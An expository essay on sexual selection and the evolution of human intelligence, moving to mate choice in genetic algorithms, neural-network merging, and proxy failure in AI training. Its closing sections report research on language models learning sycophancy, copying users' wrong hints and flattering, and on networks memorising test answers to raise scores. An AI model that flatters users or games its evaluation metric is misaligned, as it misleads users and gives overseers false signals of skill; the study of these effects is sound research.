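That speed is weaker evidence than it seems. At 25 years per generation, two million years is 80,000 generations. If the standard deviation of brain size stays at about a tenth of the average, tripling the average takes about 11 successive increases of one standard deviation, or one every 7,000 generations. Very weak selection of any kind could produce that change if it lasted long enough. In the earlier example of a runaway, tails grew by 18 standard deviations in under 300 generations. Brain size could have grown in short, rapid bursts that the fossil average doesn't show, but a runaway isn't needed to explain the average itself.

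Miller abandoned the runaway version because it predicts large differences between the sexes. After correction for body size, men's brains are only about 100 cubic centimetres larger than women's. Miller also found no apparent sex difference in g, the general factor that explains why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Men have produced most of the public art, music and philosophy in known societies, but Miller accepted that patriarchal traditions might account for this.

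Darwin's point about inheritance partly defends the runaway version. If the same genes build men's and women's brains, women's choices could enlarge both. But a large brain uses a lot of energy, and if it brought women no benefit, selection would have had tens of thousands of generations to shrink theirs. The similarity between the sexes is therefore good evidence against a runaway in useless mental display, but weaker evidence against one in an ability that women could also use.

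### The brain as an indicator of good genes

In Miller's preferred version of the hypothesis, mental abilities show how few harmful mutations a person carries. The reasoning resembles genic capture, with articulate and inventive behaviour as the ornament. Miller estimates that brain growth depends on about half of all human genes, and cites a 1999 estimate that each person is born with at least 1.6 new harmful mutations.

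Miller relied on Zahavi's handicap principle to explain why people cannot fake these displays, although his own theory doesn't need the principle's claim that honest signals must be wasteful. To Miller, art, music and humour seemed more likely to be handicaps than intelligence, which may reveal fitness without being a large burden.

#### Choice by both sexes

Miller attributes the similarity between the sexes to mutual choice. Men may accept casual partners readily, but both men and women are choosy about long-term partners, so both have reason to display. In his "fitness matching" model, people with the best fitness indicators pair with one another, and the rest pair with others of similar rank.

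Suppose half of all men and half of all women carry 8 harmful mutations and the rest carry 12. A child inherits, on average, half of each parent's mutations. If people pair at random, the children of someone with 8 mutations average 9, because half of the possible partners carry 12. If people with 8 can recognise and choose one another, their children average 8. If each mutation lowers fitness by 1 per cent, men and women with 8 who can show their quality will have children who are about 1 per cent fitter, even if everyone has one partner for life.

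The people left over also pair with one another, and their children average 12 mutations. Matching concentrates mutations in fewer families, so selection can remove them faster, but matching alone does not reduce the total number.

#### Talk, art, humour and kindness

Language plays the largest part in Miller's account, because conversation can reveal memory, personality and plans, which no other animal's courtship can. Miller supposes that a couple talked for two hours a day at three words a second and conceived after about three months. By then each would have spoken about a million words, which is ample for the other to notice if they were dull. Miller also argues that an average vocabulary of 60,000 words far exceeds practical needs, since Basic English, an artificial language of 850 words, is enough for trade and even for astronomy textbooks.

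Miller compares human artists to bowerbirds. A male bowerbird builds and decorates a structure that doesn't serve as a nest, and females inspect several before choosing a mate. A beautiful object could similarly advertise its maker's skill, patience and access to rare materials. Miller's explanation of humour and creativity starts from primates' attraction to novelty, a bias that could have existed before humour did. Generosity could advertise that a person has resources to spare. In a survey of 37 cultures by the psychologist David Buss, kindness was the trait people most wanted in a mate.

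The two versions make different predictions, and both differ from the plainer view that intelligence evolved because it was useful:

| | Runaway through female choice | Indicator with mutual choice | Usefulness alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between the sexes | Large, unless both inherit the trait equally | Small | Small if both face similar tasks |
| Link between ability and good genes | Not required | Required | Possible |
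| Attraction to real ability | Strong in women | Present in both sexes | Not required, but an able partner may be useful |
| Advantage in mating | Able men have more partners | Able people have better partners, not necessarily more | Not required |

### What people say they want

People generally say they want an intelligent partner, but not an extremely intelligent one. Gignac, Darbyshire and Ooi (2018), in *Some people are attracted sexually to intelligence*, asked 383 people to rate hypothetical partners at different percentiles of intelligence. Average ratings for both sexual attraction and long-term partnership peaked at the 90th percentile, an IQ of about 120. Between the 25th and 75th percentiles, intelligence raised a person's appeal as a long-term partner more than it raised sexual attraction.

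A preference that peaks at the 90th percentile of intelligence could still select for higher intelligence, because most people are below that level. In Lande's terms, this selection would eventually stop if the preference is absolute, for an IQ of 120 by today's standard, but not if it is relative, for someone more intelligent than 90% of people. Gignac and colleagues described partners by percentile, so we can't tell from the ratings which kind of preference people have.

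In a follow-up, *The costs of being exceptionally intelligent* (2020), about 60 per cent of the participants who lowered their ratings for partners at the 99th percentile gave compatibility as the reason, and about 40 per cent worried about social skills. Participants with higher IQs gave higher ratings to partners at the 90th percentile. In the 2018 study, participants with higher IQs had also given lower ratings to partners of average or below-average intelligence. People may therefore want a partner like themselves. That preference would explain why couples resemble each other in intelligence without requiring everyone to compete for the cleverest partners, as Miller's matching model does.

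The University of Western Australia's *Being too intelligent and easygoing may harm chances finding love* describes another study by Gignac in which exceptional easygoingness also reduced a person's appeal, so the drop at the very top is not limited to intelligence.

### Measured intelligence and attraction

People may not choose the partners they say they want. In an early test with real men, women who watched videos of them were more attracted to the men who scored higher on an intelligence measure, but the study included only 15 men. *Intelligence can be detected but is not found attractive* (Driebe, Sidari and colleagues, 2021) reports two much larger studies.

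In the first study, 88 men aged 19 to 31 took eight intelligence tests. The team photographed them and filmed them reading vowels and difficult newspaper headlines aloud, miming a word, and trying to make the experimenter laugh within 30 seconds. Separate groups of women, 179 in all, rated the men's looks, intelligence, funniness or appeal as a mate. Some rated the men's appeal repeatedly as they saw more of the material, so the team could measure how much the headlines and jokes added to the appeal of a man's looks and voice.

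The women could judge intelligence to some extent, as their average rating of a man's intelligence correlated at 0.34 with his test results. But men who scored higher were slightly less appealing as sexual partners, and seeing them read headlines or tell jokes did not make them more appealing relative to other men. Men who seemed intelligent or funny were more appealing, but men with higher scores did not seem funnier (correlation −0.14, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.34 to 0.07).

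The second study put 763 Australian psychology students through three-minute speed dates, after which they took a vocabulary test:

| Predictor | Estimated effect on appeal as a mate | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Measured vocabulary | −0.01 | −0.07 to 0.04 |
| How intelligent the partner thought them | 0.30 | 0.26 to 0.34 |
| How funny the partner thought them | 0.41 | 0.38 to 0.45 |

Driebe and colleagues argue that these results count against Miller's hypothesis. If attraction to intelligence had evolved because intelligence indicates good genes, people should respond to intelligence once they can detect it. They should also respond to it in a purely sexual partner, who offers good genes but no income or help with children.

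The speed dates are a weaker test than this argument suggests, because a one-unit increase in measured vocabulary raised the intelligence rating a student received by only 0.08. Even if each unit of perceived intelligence caused the full 0.30 increase in appeal, a one-unit increase in vocabulary would raise appeal by 0.08 × 0.30 = 0.024, which is within the interval the study found. The students' real preferences might therefore have had an effect too small to detect in this study.

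The video study is harder to dismiss, since the women judged intelligence more accurately and the effect was still the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts. However, they found most of the men unappealing, with an average rating of 19 out of 100 in one of the rating studies, so few of these men were plausible choices. Neither study followed a courtship beyond the first meeting, whereas Miller's couples talked for about 180 hours. There is good evidence that intelligence adds little to initial attraction, but much less about whom people keep as partners.

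Both studies also found that being seen as intelligent mattered more than measured intelligence. PsyPost's *Intelligence and emotional competence appear to have little influence* reports the same pattern from the University of Graz in Austria, where people's first impressions depended more on how able someone seemed than on measured ability. Looks may explain part of this. In *Perceived Intelligence Is Associated with Measured Intelligence in Men but Not Women*, ratings of intelligence and attractiveness for 80 photographed faces correlated at 0.76, and at 0.90 for the women's faces. Driebe and colleagues also cite an experiment in which fluent speakers seemed more intelligent but did not score higher. Mate choice based on such cues would favour good looks and fluency, and would favour intelligence only to the extent that it was correlated with them.

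Counts of sexual partners also give Miller's hypothesis little support. Driebe and colleagues cite a study, co-written by Miller, in which verbal intelligence correlated with a measure of the number of partners at 0.23 in women but only 0.05 in men, the reverse of what we would expect from a runaway driven by female choice. Among men in the UK Biobank, a large British health database, genes associated with higher intelligence were also associated with fewer partners (genetic correlation −0.18). But these figures don't measure the quality of the partners, which is the benefit that matters under mutual choice.

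### Artists and musicians

Studies of creative people provide better evidence for a mating advantage. *The sexual selection of creativity*, a review, cites studies in which male and female poets and painters had more sexual partners than people in other professions, and others in which men who produced more art had more partners. It notes that the reason is unclear. Artists may meet more people, be more famous or care less about convention.

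The psychologist Daniel Nettle has used this advantage to explain why schizophrenia persists although patients have fewer children. According to *Reduced Fertility in Patients' Families Is Consistent with the Sexual Selection Model*, Nettle proposed that schizotypy, a proneness to psychosis that many healthy people have to some degree, makes people more creative and so helps them find mates. The benefit seems most likely in short relationships, which does not fit easily with Miller's account, in which creative display helps both sexes secure long-term partners. A gene that raises the risk of schizophrenia is also a poor indicator of good health.

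Some of the evidence on artistic appeal, if reliable, concerns mood and image and has little to do with ability. *Evolution of Artistic and Athletic Propensities* lists experiments in which background music made women rate photographs of men as more attractive, and in which women were more receptive to an online friend request from a man holding a guitar. The men in the photographs had not played the music, and a guitar in a picture doesn't show that its owner can play.

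Mosing, Verweij and colleagues, in *Did sexual selection shape human music*, tested musical ability directly, using data on more than 10,000 Swedish twins. If music evolved as an indicator of good genes, musical people should have more success in mating and do well in other traits that might reflect good genes. Twin data can also help explain why two traits go together. Identical twins share all their genes, while fraternal twins share about half, so if one twin's musical ability predicts the other's mating success more strongly in identical pairs, some of the same genes probably affect both traits.

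The first prediction failed. Pacific Standard's *Musicians May Not Have Better Sex Lives After All* reports that musical aptitude and achievement did not bring more sexual success, and that on some measures musical people did worse. The second prediction had more support, since musical skill was associated with general cognitive ability. Musical ability could thus indicate something about a person's mind without bringing modern Swedes more sexual success. A defender of mutual choice could reply that musical people may seek fewer but better partners. *The sexual selection of creativity* cites a study in which musical people of both sexes were indeed less inclined to casual sex.

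The interpretation of an even larger data set depends heavily on the version of the theory. *Sex Differences in Human Music Perception are Negligible* (2023) tested 360,009 men and 194,291 women from 208 countries. The largest difference it found was 0.11 standard deviations, so a random member of the better-scoring sex would outscore a random member of the other about 53 per cent of the time. The study concludes that music is unlikely to have evolved through sexual selection. That conclusion follows if men sang and women chose, but if both sexes chose, Miller would expect a negligible difference. We would also expect one if music was useful to both sexes.

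### How far present preferences reveal the past

Miller considers the theory unusually testable because people have probably inherited their ancestors' preferences, so researchers can measure prehistoric selection by studying people today. But people may say they value intelligence because they have learned that intelligent people tend to have better health and higher incomes. An ancient preference may also have faded, as costly preferences do in Day's model. Most of the studies above used students or other educated volunteers, among whom very low intelligence is rare, so they would miss the effect if people mainly avoid partners of very low intelligence.

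This objection weakens the evidence on both sides. A defender can use it to explain away the speed-dating results, but cannot then cite surveys in which people say they want clever partners. Without evidence from living people, Miller's case rests mainly on the design of the abilities, and much of that evidence has other explanations. For example, Miller argues that ornaments vary more between individuals than traits shaped by survival do, but Rowe and Houle found that fecundity and other traits closely tied to fitness also have plenty of genetic variation.

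The fact that only humans have language is also weak evidence that sexual selection shaped it. Worden (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Language*, revives the claim that language evolved partly as a display, in this case of the ability to read other people's intentions. Worden argues that sexual selection explains why language is so powerful and why other species lack it, since sexual selection tends to exaggerate a trait in only one species. But a theory that allows almost any trait to be exaggerated in almost any species does not predict language in humans in particular. Language could also be unique to humans because the rare conditions that made it useful occurred only once.

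### Abilities with many uses

Critics of the courtship theory can point out that language helps people teach children, trade, make alliances and plan hunts, so it would have spread even if no one found it attractive. Miller accepts that the book may overemphasise courtship and neglect these benefits, and applies the theory only to the more display-like abilities, attributing foraging, parenting and most social skills to other kinds of selection. But Miller argues that usefulness does not explain why people compete to speak when they would learn more by listening, or why they know so many words they hardly need. Speaking may also win allies and status, however, and a large vocabulary may be a by-product of being good at learning words.

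Miller suggests that abilities can evolve as displays before they become useful in other ways. He compares sexual selection to venture capital, which supports a new business before it makes a profit. A slightly larger brain might not have helped our ancestors find enough extra food to sustain it, but it could still have spread if it made them more attractive. Later generations could then use it for tools, planning and teaching. A peacock's train, by contrast, has few uses besides display.

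How much mate choice raises a general ability depends on the ability's genetic correlation with the display. If choosers raise a display by two genetic standard deviations and the correlation is 0.5, the general ability rises by one, while with no correlation it does not rise at all. The human studies measured correlations between people's abilities, not between their genes, but they suggest that different displays would have had very different effects. Choosing partners with large vocabularies or musical skill might also have raised general intelligence. Choosing partners who were funny in conversation might have done little for it, since in both of Driebe and colleagues' studies the people who seemed funnier were no more intelligent. The earlier studies that linked intelligence to humour used writing tasks.

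Competition between groups could also favour useful displays. Suppose men in one group win partners by burning food and men in another by sharing it. Each custom can sustain itself, because a man who ignores it attracts no one. But sharing feeds more children, so the group that shares grows and may replace the other. Miller uses this kind of argument to explain why human courtship rewards generosity more than pure waste.

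An ability's origin would also be hard to identify if its practical benefits soon outweighed its costs. Miller points out that brains grew before clear signs of technological progress appeared, as one would expect if large brains were first favored for their role in courtship. But better hunting plans, alliances and child care leave few traces in the ground, so large brains may have been useful outside courtship all along.

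Mate choice would improve some kinds of thinking more than others. Natural selection tends to favour accurate beliefs about food and danger, but Miller notes that someone choosing a mate may prefer an imaginative story to a true one. The ability to invent stories could then spread as a sign of intelligence, even if the stories were false.

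## Mate choice in artificial life and evolutionary computation

Before writing *The Mating Mind*, Miller worked with the psychologist Peter Todd on computer simulations of mate choice. They argued that mate choice could help programs find better designs for things like jet engines and robots, much as Miller later argued that courtship display produced useful mental abilities. Researchers can test whether mate choice helps a program by running the same search with and without it.

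### How a genetic algorithm works

A genetic algorithm searches for a good solution to a problem by breeding candidate solutions, each encoded as a string of bits. The program scores the candidates, picks parents, favouring those with high scores, and combines them in pairs. In crossover, an offspring takes part of its string from one parent and the rest from the other. Mutation then flips a few bits at random, and the cycle repeats with the offspring as the new population.

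If the score is the number of 1s, the parents 110010 and 001111 score 3 and 4. Swapping everything after their third bit produces the offspring 110111, which scores 5, and 001010, which scores 2. The first offspring scores higher than both parents and will probably breed.

Programmers call a candidate's score its "fitness", but once candidates also choose mates, the score corresponds to viability, because a high-scoring candidate may still fail to attract a partner. To add mate choice, a programmer gives each candidate extra genes that encode a preference and lets at least one parent accept or reject the other. Offspring inherit both the traits and the preferences, so a genetic covariance between them can build up, as in Lande's model.

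### Populations that split

In 1991, Todd and Miller simulated individuals that preferred mates similar to themselves or to a parent. Their populations sometimes split into separate species, although no barrier kept the groups apart and no trait affected survival. They called this the Quicksilver model, after the way a shaken blob of mercury breaks into smaller blobs.

Todd and Miller (1993), in *Parental Guidance Suggested*, then asked whether learning a mate preference from a parent could evolve. Biologists call this sexual imprinting, and many birds seem to do it. Lesser snow geese can be blue or white, and a blue goose raised by white foster parents usually seeks a white mate, though some researchers doubt that imprinting is the reason.

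Each simulated individual had 91 bits. Two genes of 15 bits set its traits, two more set the traits of its ideal mate, and 30 bits set its tolerance for mates that differed from this ideal. The last bit determined whether the individual imprinted, which meant using one parent's traits as its ideal instead of the inherited ones. The program picked a "mother" at random and offered her random "fathers" until a pair mated. Any individual could play either role. The chance of accepting a partner fell with distance from the ideal, and both had to accept. If the mother accepted with probability 0.6 and the father with probability 0.5, they mated with probability 0.3.

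Imprinting made mates easier to find. Individuals needed an average of 2.44 mating attempts when everyone imprinted and 3.57 when nobody did. In populations that began without imprinting, it spread to everyone in 126 generations on average, compared with 523 when the imprinting bit had no effect and could spread only by chance. A preliminary count also found that populations with imprinting split about three times as often as those without it.

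These results do not show that imprinting improves a search. When Todd and Miller added a slowly moving survival optimum, populations with imprinting tracked it less well than populations with inherited preferences, because imprinted individuals looked for mates that resembled the previous generation, whose traits were already out of date.

### Populations that keep moving

In *Evolutionary wanderlust*, Miller and Todd (1993) gave individuals a preference for mates that differed from a parent in a particular direction. The genome had about 120 bits, with two genes for traits, three for the direction and distance of the preference, and one for how far from her ideal a mother would accept a mate. Only the individual in the mother's role used the directional preference, while the father preferred mates similar to his own parent.

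Suppose the traits are antenna length and wing greenness, and a mother's parent scored 50 on both. If her genes add 3 for antenna length and 4 for wing greenness, her ideal mate scores 53 and 54. If the next generation reaches those values, a daughter with the same genes will prefer 56 and 58. The preferred values shift with the population, as they do with relative preferences in Lande's model.

In the first run, the traits did not affect survival, and all 100 individuals initially preferred mates with higher values of both. Both traits increased for about 200 generations. Then the preferences drifted, and by generation 300 one trait was decreasing. Miller and Todd call this a runaway, but the population changed at a fairly steady rate, whereas in Lande's runaway both traits accelerate.

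They then added a survival optimum. Individuals closer to it were more likely to become potential parents, but still had to find a willing mate. When preferences initially pointed away from the optimum, the population took about 200 generations to reach it. The preferences then shifted towards the optimum too, and the population stayed there for about 150 generations, until the preferences drifted again and drew it away.

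When preferences pointed towards the optimum from the start, the population reached it within 50 generations and later left it, as before. Mate choice can therefore speed up a search if the preferences already point the right way. But Miller and Todd set those preferences themselves, and an engineer could do the same only by knowing roughly where the best design was.

### Songs and listeners

In *Too many love songs* (1997), Werner and Todd gave males a display with far more possible forms. Each male's genome held a tune of 32 notes, chosen from 24 pitches. Each female's genome held a 24 × 24 table of numbers for how strongly she expected any pitch to follow any other. She used the table to rate the tunes she heard and chose her mate by these ratings.

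Some females preferred songs that surprised them. Suppose a female expects G to follow C with a probability of 0.7, and F sharp with a probability of 0.1. A tune that moves from C to F sharp then scores 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 for that step. To score well, a male has to sing notes that create a strong expectation and then break it, so a random tune is not the best one.

With this taste, males evolved a wide and constantly changing variety of songs. The simulation shows that how choosers judge displays can determine whether the displays settle or keep changing. But the songs served only to attract mates, so the simulation could not show whether this variety would help solve a practical problem.

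### The claim about local optima

A local optimum is a design that is better than all similar designs but worse than some very different one. Genetic algorithms often get stuck at local optima because the best candidates have most of the offspring, so the population soon consists of near-copies. Any small change makes the design worse, and crossover between near-copies just produces more near-copies.

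Todd and Miller argue in *Biodiversity through sexual selection* that mate choice can help a population escape a local optimum. Preferences can drift until they favour mates slightly away from the optimum. Mate choice then moves the population downhill, where it may reach the slope of a higher peak and climb it by natural selection. Genetic drift can also move a population off a peak, but Todd and Miller expect mate choice to do so faster because it pushes consistently in one direction. They also suggest that a population that splits into several species could explore several peaks at once.

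Todd and Miller's evidence is a run of 3,000 generations with a single survival optimum in the middle of the range. Without mate choice, the population gathered at the optimum wherever it started, but with directional preferences it spent long periods elsewhere. They write that such a population would find a stronger peak if there were one, though it would usually leave that one too. They show no run with two peaks, so they demonstrate that mate choice helps a population leave an optimum, but not that it helps the population find a better one.

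Leaving the better peak matters less to an engineer than to a species, because a program can save the best design it has found. A more serious problem is that their individuals had only two traits. If a higher peak covers a tenth of the range of each trait, it takes up a hundredth of the space with two traits but only one ten-billionth with ten. A population that wanders at random will soon find the peak with two traits, but almost never with ten. A fair test would also have to compare mate choice with simpler ways to keep a population moving, such as a higher mutation rate.

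### Tests on practical problems

#### No faster convergence

In *Love before Sex*, Wan Abdullah (2004) tested whether mate choice speeds up a genetic algorithm. Each of the 30 individuals had 18 "physical" bits that determined its score and a set of "love" bits that described its ideal mate. An individual met five random suitors and mated with the one whose physical bits were most like its love bits.

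The score was a sum of nine terms with random positive weights. Three terms each counted if a single bit was 1, three if both bits of a pair were 1, and three if all bits of a triple were 1. Random strings average about 29 per cent of the maximum score. Over 100 trials for each setting, populations with mate choice improved no faster than populations without it, however many suitors each individual met. Adding genes for choosing mates by their love bits made no difference either.

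This is good evidence against a general gain in speed, but it does not test the claim about local optima. All the weights are positive, so changing a 0 to a 1 never lowers the score, and a population never has to get worse before it can improve.

As the runs went on, the chosen mates came to resemble the choosers' ideals more closely, although the love bits did not affect the score. Wan Abdullah found this counterintuitive. The indirect selection behind Fisher's process may explain it. Individuals whose love bits happened to describe high-scoring mates would have had high-scoring offspring that inherited those love bits.

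#### Encoding an ideal partner

António Leitão developed a method for genetic programming, in which the candidates are small programs or formulas instead of strings of bits. A common task is to find a formula that fits a set of numbers. In Leitão's method, each individual carries two formulas, one that is a possible solution to the problem and one that describes an ideal partner. The chooser is the best of five individuals drawn at random. It then selects, from five random displayers, the one whose formula gives results closest to those of its ideal.

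For example, suppose the target is x⁴ + x³ + x² + x and a chooser's ideal is x². At x = 0, 1 and 2, the target gives 0, 4 and 30, and the ideal gives 0, 1 and 4. One displayer, 2x, gives 0, 2 and 4, and another, 3x, gives 0, 3 and 6. The chooser picks 2x because it is closer to the ideal, although 3x is closer to the target.

Simões, Lourenço and Machado (2023), in *All You Need Is Sex for Diversity*, report that Leitão tested a mate-choice method on 52 problems and that it outperformed the standard method, which chooses both parents for their scores. With mutation, the advantage was statistically significant on more than half of the problems. But Leitão's method both adds a mate preference and stops selecting the second parent for its score. To separate the effects of these two changes, Simões and colleagues added a third method that picks the second parent at random. They ran each method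 30 times for 1,500 generations on three target formulas, with populations of 100 and two mutation rates.

The table gives the percentage of formulas in the final population that were unique:

| Target formula and mutation rate | Ideal partner | Random partner | Both parents chosen by score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koza-1, 5% | 84.8 | 77.2 | 64.3 |
| Koza-1, 10% | 86.4 | 77.4 | 66.6 |
| Nguyen-6, 5% | 84.2 | 79.0 | 63.2 |
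| Nguyen-6, 10% | 86.8 | 78.3 | 62.2 |
| Pagie-1, 5% | 86.0 | 83.8 | 61.5 |
| Pagie-1, 10% | 88.4 | 84.6 | 67.6 |

The averages are about 86, 80 and 64 per cent. Nearly three-quarters of the gain in diversity therefore came from no longer choosing the second parent by score, which requires no preferences. Preferences added 6 points on average, a significant difference for the first two formulas but not for Pagie-1. Counting unique formulas gives only a rough measure of diversity, because x + x² and x² + x count as different but give the same results.

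Despite the extra diversity, accuracy did not differ significantly between the three methods. On Nguyen-6 at the lower mutation rate, the share of runs that found a very accurate formula was 26.7 percentage points higher with ideal partners than with the standard method. At the higher rate, it was 26.7 points lower. Neither difference was significant.

#### Preferences that collapse

Simões, Lourenço and Machado (2025), in *On the Dynamics of Mating Preferences in Genetic Programming*, examined how ideals of a mate evolve. Programmers draw a formula as a tree, with operations such as addition at the branching points. The team measured each tree's depth, the number of levels below the top, and compared different kinds of mutation.

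When mutation could replace a branch with a new random one, the ideals settled at a depth of about 7 and the solutions at about 14. When mutation could change symbols but not add branches, or when there was no mutation, nearly all the ideals shrank to a single symbol, such as x. In another set of runs, the team allowed new branches only until generation 600, and the ideals collapsed soon afterwards.

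Simões and colleagues think the preference for very simple partners is more likely to have spread because crossover tends to produce many small trees than because it led to better offspring. Nothing selected for larger ideals, and choosers with single-symbol ideals rarely produced the best offspring of a generation until nearly everyone had such ideals. Fisher's process was too weak to maintain complex preferences, so they persisted only through a steady supply of new branches. Crossover's bias toward small trees resembles the biased mutation in Pomiankowski's model, but it shrinks the preference instead of the ornament.

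The team also compared Leitão's method with the standard one in ten tests. Leitão's method was significantly more accurate in two and significantly less accurate in two. One of the tests where it was less accurate was the only real-world problem, predicting the progress of diabetes in 442 patients from ten measurements. Its error there was about a tenth higher.

It did produce shorter formulas, with an average depth of about 14 compared with 16 when mutation could add branches. This is useful because formulas in genetic programming tend to grow without becoming more accurate. However, runs that kept complex ideals took about twice as long as those whose ideals collapsed.

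### Choosing which neural networks to merge

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many numbers, called parameters, that training adjusts. Model merging combines the parameters of two trained networks into one, in the hope that it will have the skills of both. *Competition and Attraction Improve Model Fusion* (Abrantes, Lange and Tang, 2025) describes Sakana AI's method for evolving such mergers. Each merger takes a lot of computation, so it makes sense to choose the pairs carefully.

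The program first picks network A, favouring networks that solve problems few others can solve. It then picks a partner B, favouring those with a high attraction score:

g(A, B) = Σ (cⱼ / zⱼ) × max(Bⱼ − Aⱼ, 0)

Aⱼ and Bⱼ are the two networks' scores on problem j, zⱼ is the total score of all networks on that problem, and cⱼ is the most credit the problem can give. The full formula also has a tiny constant to prevent division by zero. Suppose each problem is worth 1 and A fails two of them. Eight networks solve the first and two solve the second. A partner that solves only the first has an attraction of 1/8, while one that solves only the second has 1/2. The formula favours partners that have rare skills A lacks, even if they score lower overall.

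Abrantes and colleagues first evolved small networks that recognise handwritten digits. Choosing partners by attraction made little difference when the networks started with random parameters, but it improved accuracy throughout when the search started from one network trained on the digits 0 to 4 and another trained on 5 to 9. This is the clearest case in which partner choice helped a search. It helped because each original network had the skills the other lacked.

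The benefit was much less clear for two language models, one good at mathematics and the other at shopping on a simulated website. The table shows average scores on tests of both skills, with three runs of each evolutionary method:

| Model or method | Mathematics | Web shopping | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics specialist | 74.2 | 0.0 | 37.1 |
| Shopping specialist | 6.3 | 88.9 | 47.6 |
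| Full method with attraction | 40.2 | 86.8 | 63.5 |
| Same method without attraction | 40.3 | 85.8 | 63.0 |
| Same method without flexible split points | 34.3 | 88.0 | 61.2 |
| Ordinary genetic algorithm | 32.2 | 87.9 | 60.1 |

Attraction raised the average by only 0.45 points, less than the variation between runs, although Abrantes and colleagues say it played a crucial role. Flexible split points, which let the program vary where it divides the parameters between the parents, added over 2 points.

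The attraction score is also a fixed formula, whereas the other simulations used inherited preferences. Because the score cannot drift or evolve along with the networks' skills, the method avoids the wandering that Miller and Todd observed but cannot produce Fisher's process.

### Whether any of these runs produced a costly ornament

Most of these simulations could not have produced an ornament that reduced survival. In the imprinting and song simulations, the displayed traits did not affect survival. Miller and Todd's population that left its survival optimum came closest, since its members' traits then made them less likely to become potential parents. But Miller and Todd set a minimum distance between a mother's ideal and her parent's traits, so preferences could change direction but not disappear. A mother also lost nothing by rejecting a father unless she failed 500 times. Day's model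 suggests that the preference would probably have faded if choosing had reduced the number of her offspring and indifference had been possible.

Something similar happened in genetic programming. Formulas that bred only as displayers became worse at the task over the generations, because they could leave offspring by matching a chooser's ideal even if they solved the problem badly. They also tended to become simpler, whereas a peacock's train is elaborate, so Chandler and colleagues' self-copying programs are a better example of a growing display.

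In model merging, a network can become more attractive only by scoring better on problems that its partner does badly on, so an ornament unrelated to the task would not make it more attractive. But the program calculates attraction from a fixed set of training problems, so a network that had memorised the answers would be just as attractive as one that could work them out.

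## Learning systems selected by a fixed judge

A network that memorises test answers raises its score without gaining the skill the score is meant to measure. In *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024) call this kind of divergence proxy failure and argue that the peacock's train is another case.

In their account, a regulator cannot observe its goal directly, so it rewards or selects agents by a proxy that it can observe. In 1902, French officials in Hanoi wanted fewer rats and paid residents for rat tails. Rats without tails soon appeared in the city, perhaps because residents had released them to breed, and some people farmed rats for the bounty. In peafowl, the regulator is the population of peahens, the agents are peacocks, the proxy is the train and the goal is healthy offspring.

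A proxy comes under pressure to fail when agents gain by scoring higher on it and some ways of scoring higher do nothing for the goal. Females of many fish and birds prefer redder males, and biologists often take the red pigment as a sign of health. Some male fish make a different red pigment that may be easier to produce, and some male birds have feather structures that make the same amount of pigment look brighter. The proxy need not fail completely, because it can stay informative even while every agent's score rises.

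### Whose goal counts

The biologist Nonacs objected that a peahen's preference does not fail. Her evolutionary goal is to leave as many descendants as possible, and a son with a showy train will give her more grandchildren than a healthy son whom no female wants. John and colleagues accept this view as valid but reply that there is no single correct goal. They imagine a second island where predators catch any peacock with a longer tail than average. The peafowl there would waste less on display and be fitter on average.

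Nonacs is right about Fisher's process while trains are still getting longer. But on Lande's line of equilibria, a long train no longer predicts more grandchildren, so a peahen neither gains nor loses by choosing a male with one.

A learning agent's trait, like an elk's antlers, can benefit its bearer and burden the population. It can also affect the developer, who chose the score for a purpose, and other people. An exaggerated sales pitch may help the company that trained the program and harm the customer who believes it, so calling the exaggeration useless is unclear unless we specify for whom.

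### A taste that stays the same

The judges in this section do not change while the policy learns from them. This corresponds to Lande's model with the genetic covariance B set to zero. In the earlier example, tails under that condition grew to 2 units and stopped. Sensory bias is a close biological match when the preference does not change later.

A fixed judge can still change a policy a great deal, especially if it always gives higher scores for more of some trait. Many training methods therefore penalize the policy for moving away from the original model, which limits the change much as the need to survive limits the length of an animal's tail. But a fixed judge's preference does not strengthen as the trait grows, so the change does not accelerate as it does in runaway selection.

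### The Price equation in training

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive the Price equation for language models in post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict text. They treat every possible pair of a prompt and an answer as a member of a population. A pair's frequency is the probability that it occurs when the model answers. If s is the amount of some trait in a pair, such as flattery, and T is its average, one training update changes the average by

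ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E(ω Δs)

Here ω is a pair's probability after the update divided by its probability before. It replaces the number of offspring, and its average is always 1 because the probabilities add up to 1 before and after the update.

Suppose a model gives four answers with equal probability and the first two flatter the user. An update changes their probabilities to 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent. Dividing each new probability by the old one gives ω values of 1.6, 1.2, 0.8 and 0.4. The covariance between ω and flattery is 0.2, which equals the rise in the share of flattering answers from 50 to 70 per cent. The reward does not appear in the equation, so the covariance does not show that flattery was rewarded. The two answers may have gained only because they were correct.

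The second term, transmission, is zero for any trait of the text itself, because the same words are equally flattering whichever version of the model wrote them. It can be nonzero for traits inside the network, because an update can change how the network represents the same text.

### Learning to follow wrong hints

Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user whether or not the user is right. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small language model, on arithmetic questions with four options. Each prompt included a hint, such as a user's guess that the answer was B. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct.

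The hints were correct 10, 25, 50, 75 or 90 per cent of the time, and a control condition had no hints. The team ran each condition for 100 updates with each of three random seeds. They then gave every model 512 questions, each with two different wrong hints, and measured how much its answers shifted when the hint changed.

When hints are right with probability p, a model that cannot yet do the sums is right with probability p if it copies them, and with probability (1 − p)/3 if it picks one of the other three options at random. Copying is therefore more accurate when p is greater than 1/4.

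| Hints correct in training | Copying is right | Guessing another option is right | Runs that came to follow almost every wrong hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 30% | 0 of 3 |
| 25% | 25% | 25% | 0 of 3 |
| 50% | 50% | 17% | 1 of 3 |
| 75% | 75% | 8% | 2 of 3 |
| 90% | 90% | 3% | 2 of 3 |

Copying beats guessing only when hints are right more than a quarter of the time, and copying took over only in those conditions. Doing the arithmetic is better still, and models trained without hints got 99 per cent of the questions right when tested without hints. Runs with equally accurate hints may have ended so differently because some models learned the arithmetic first and others learned to copy first. Three runs per condition are too few to show that hints that are right 75 per cent of the time are more dangerous than hints that are right 50 per cent of the time.

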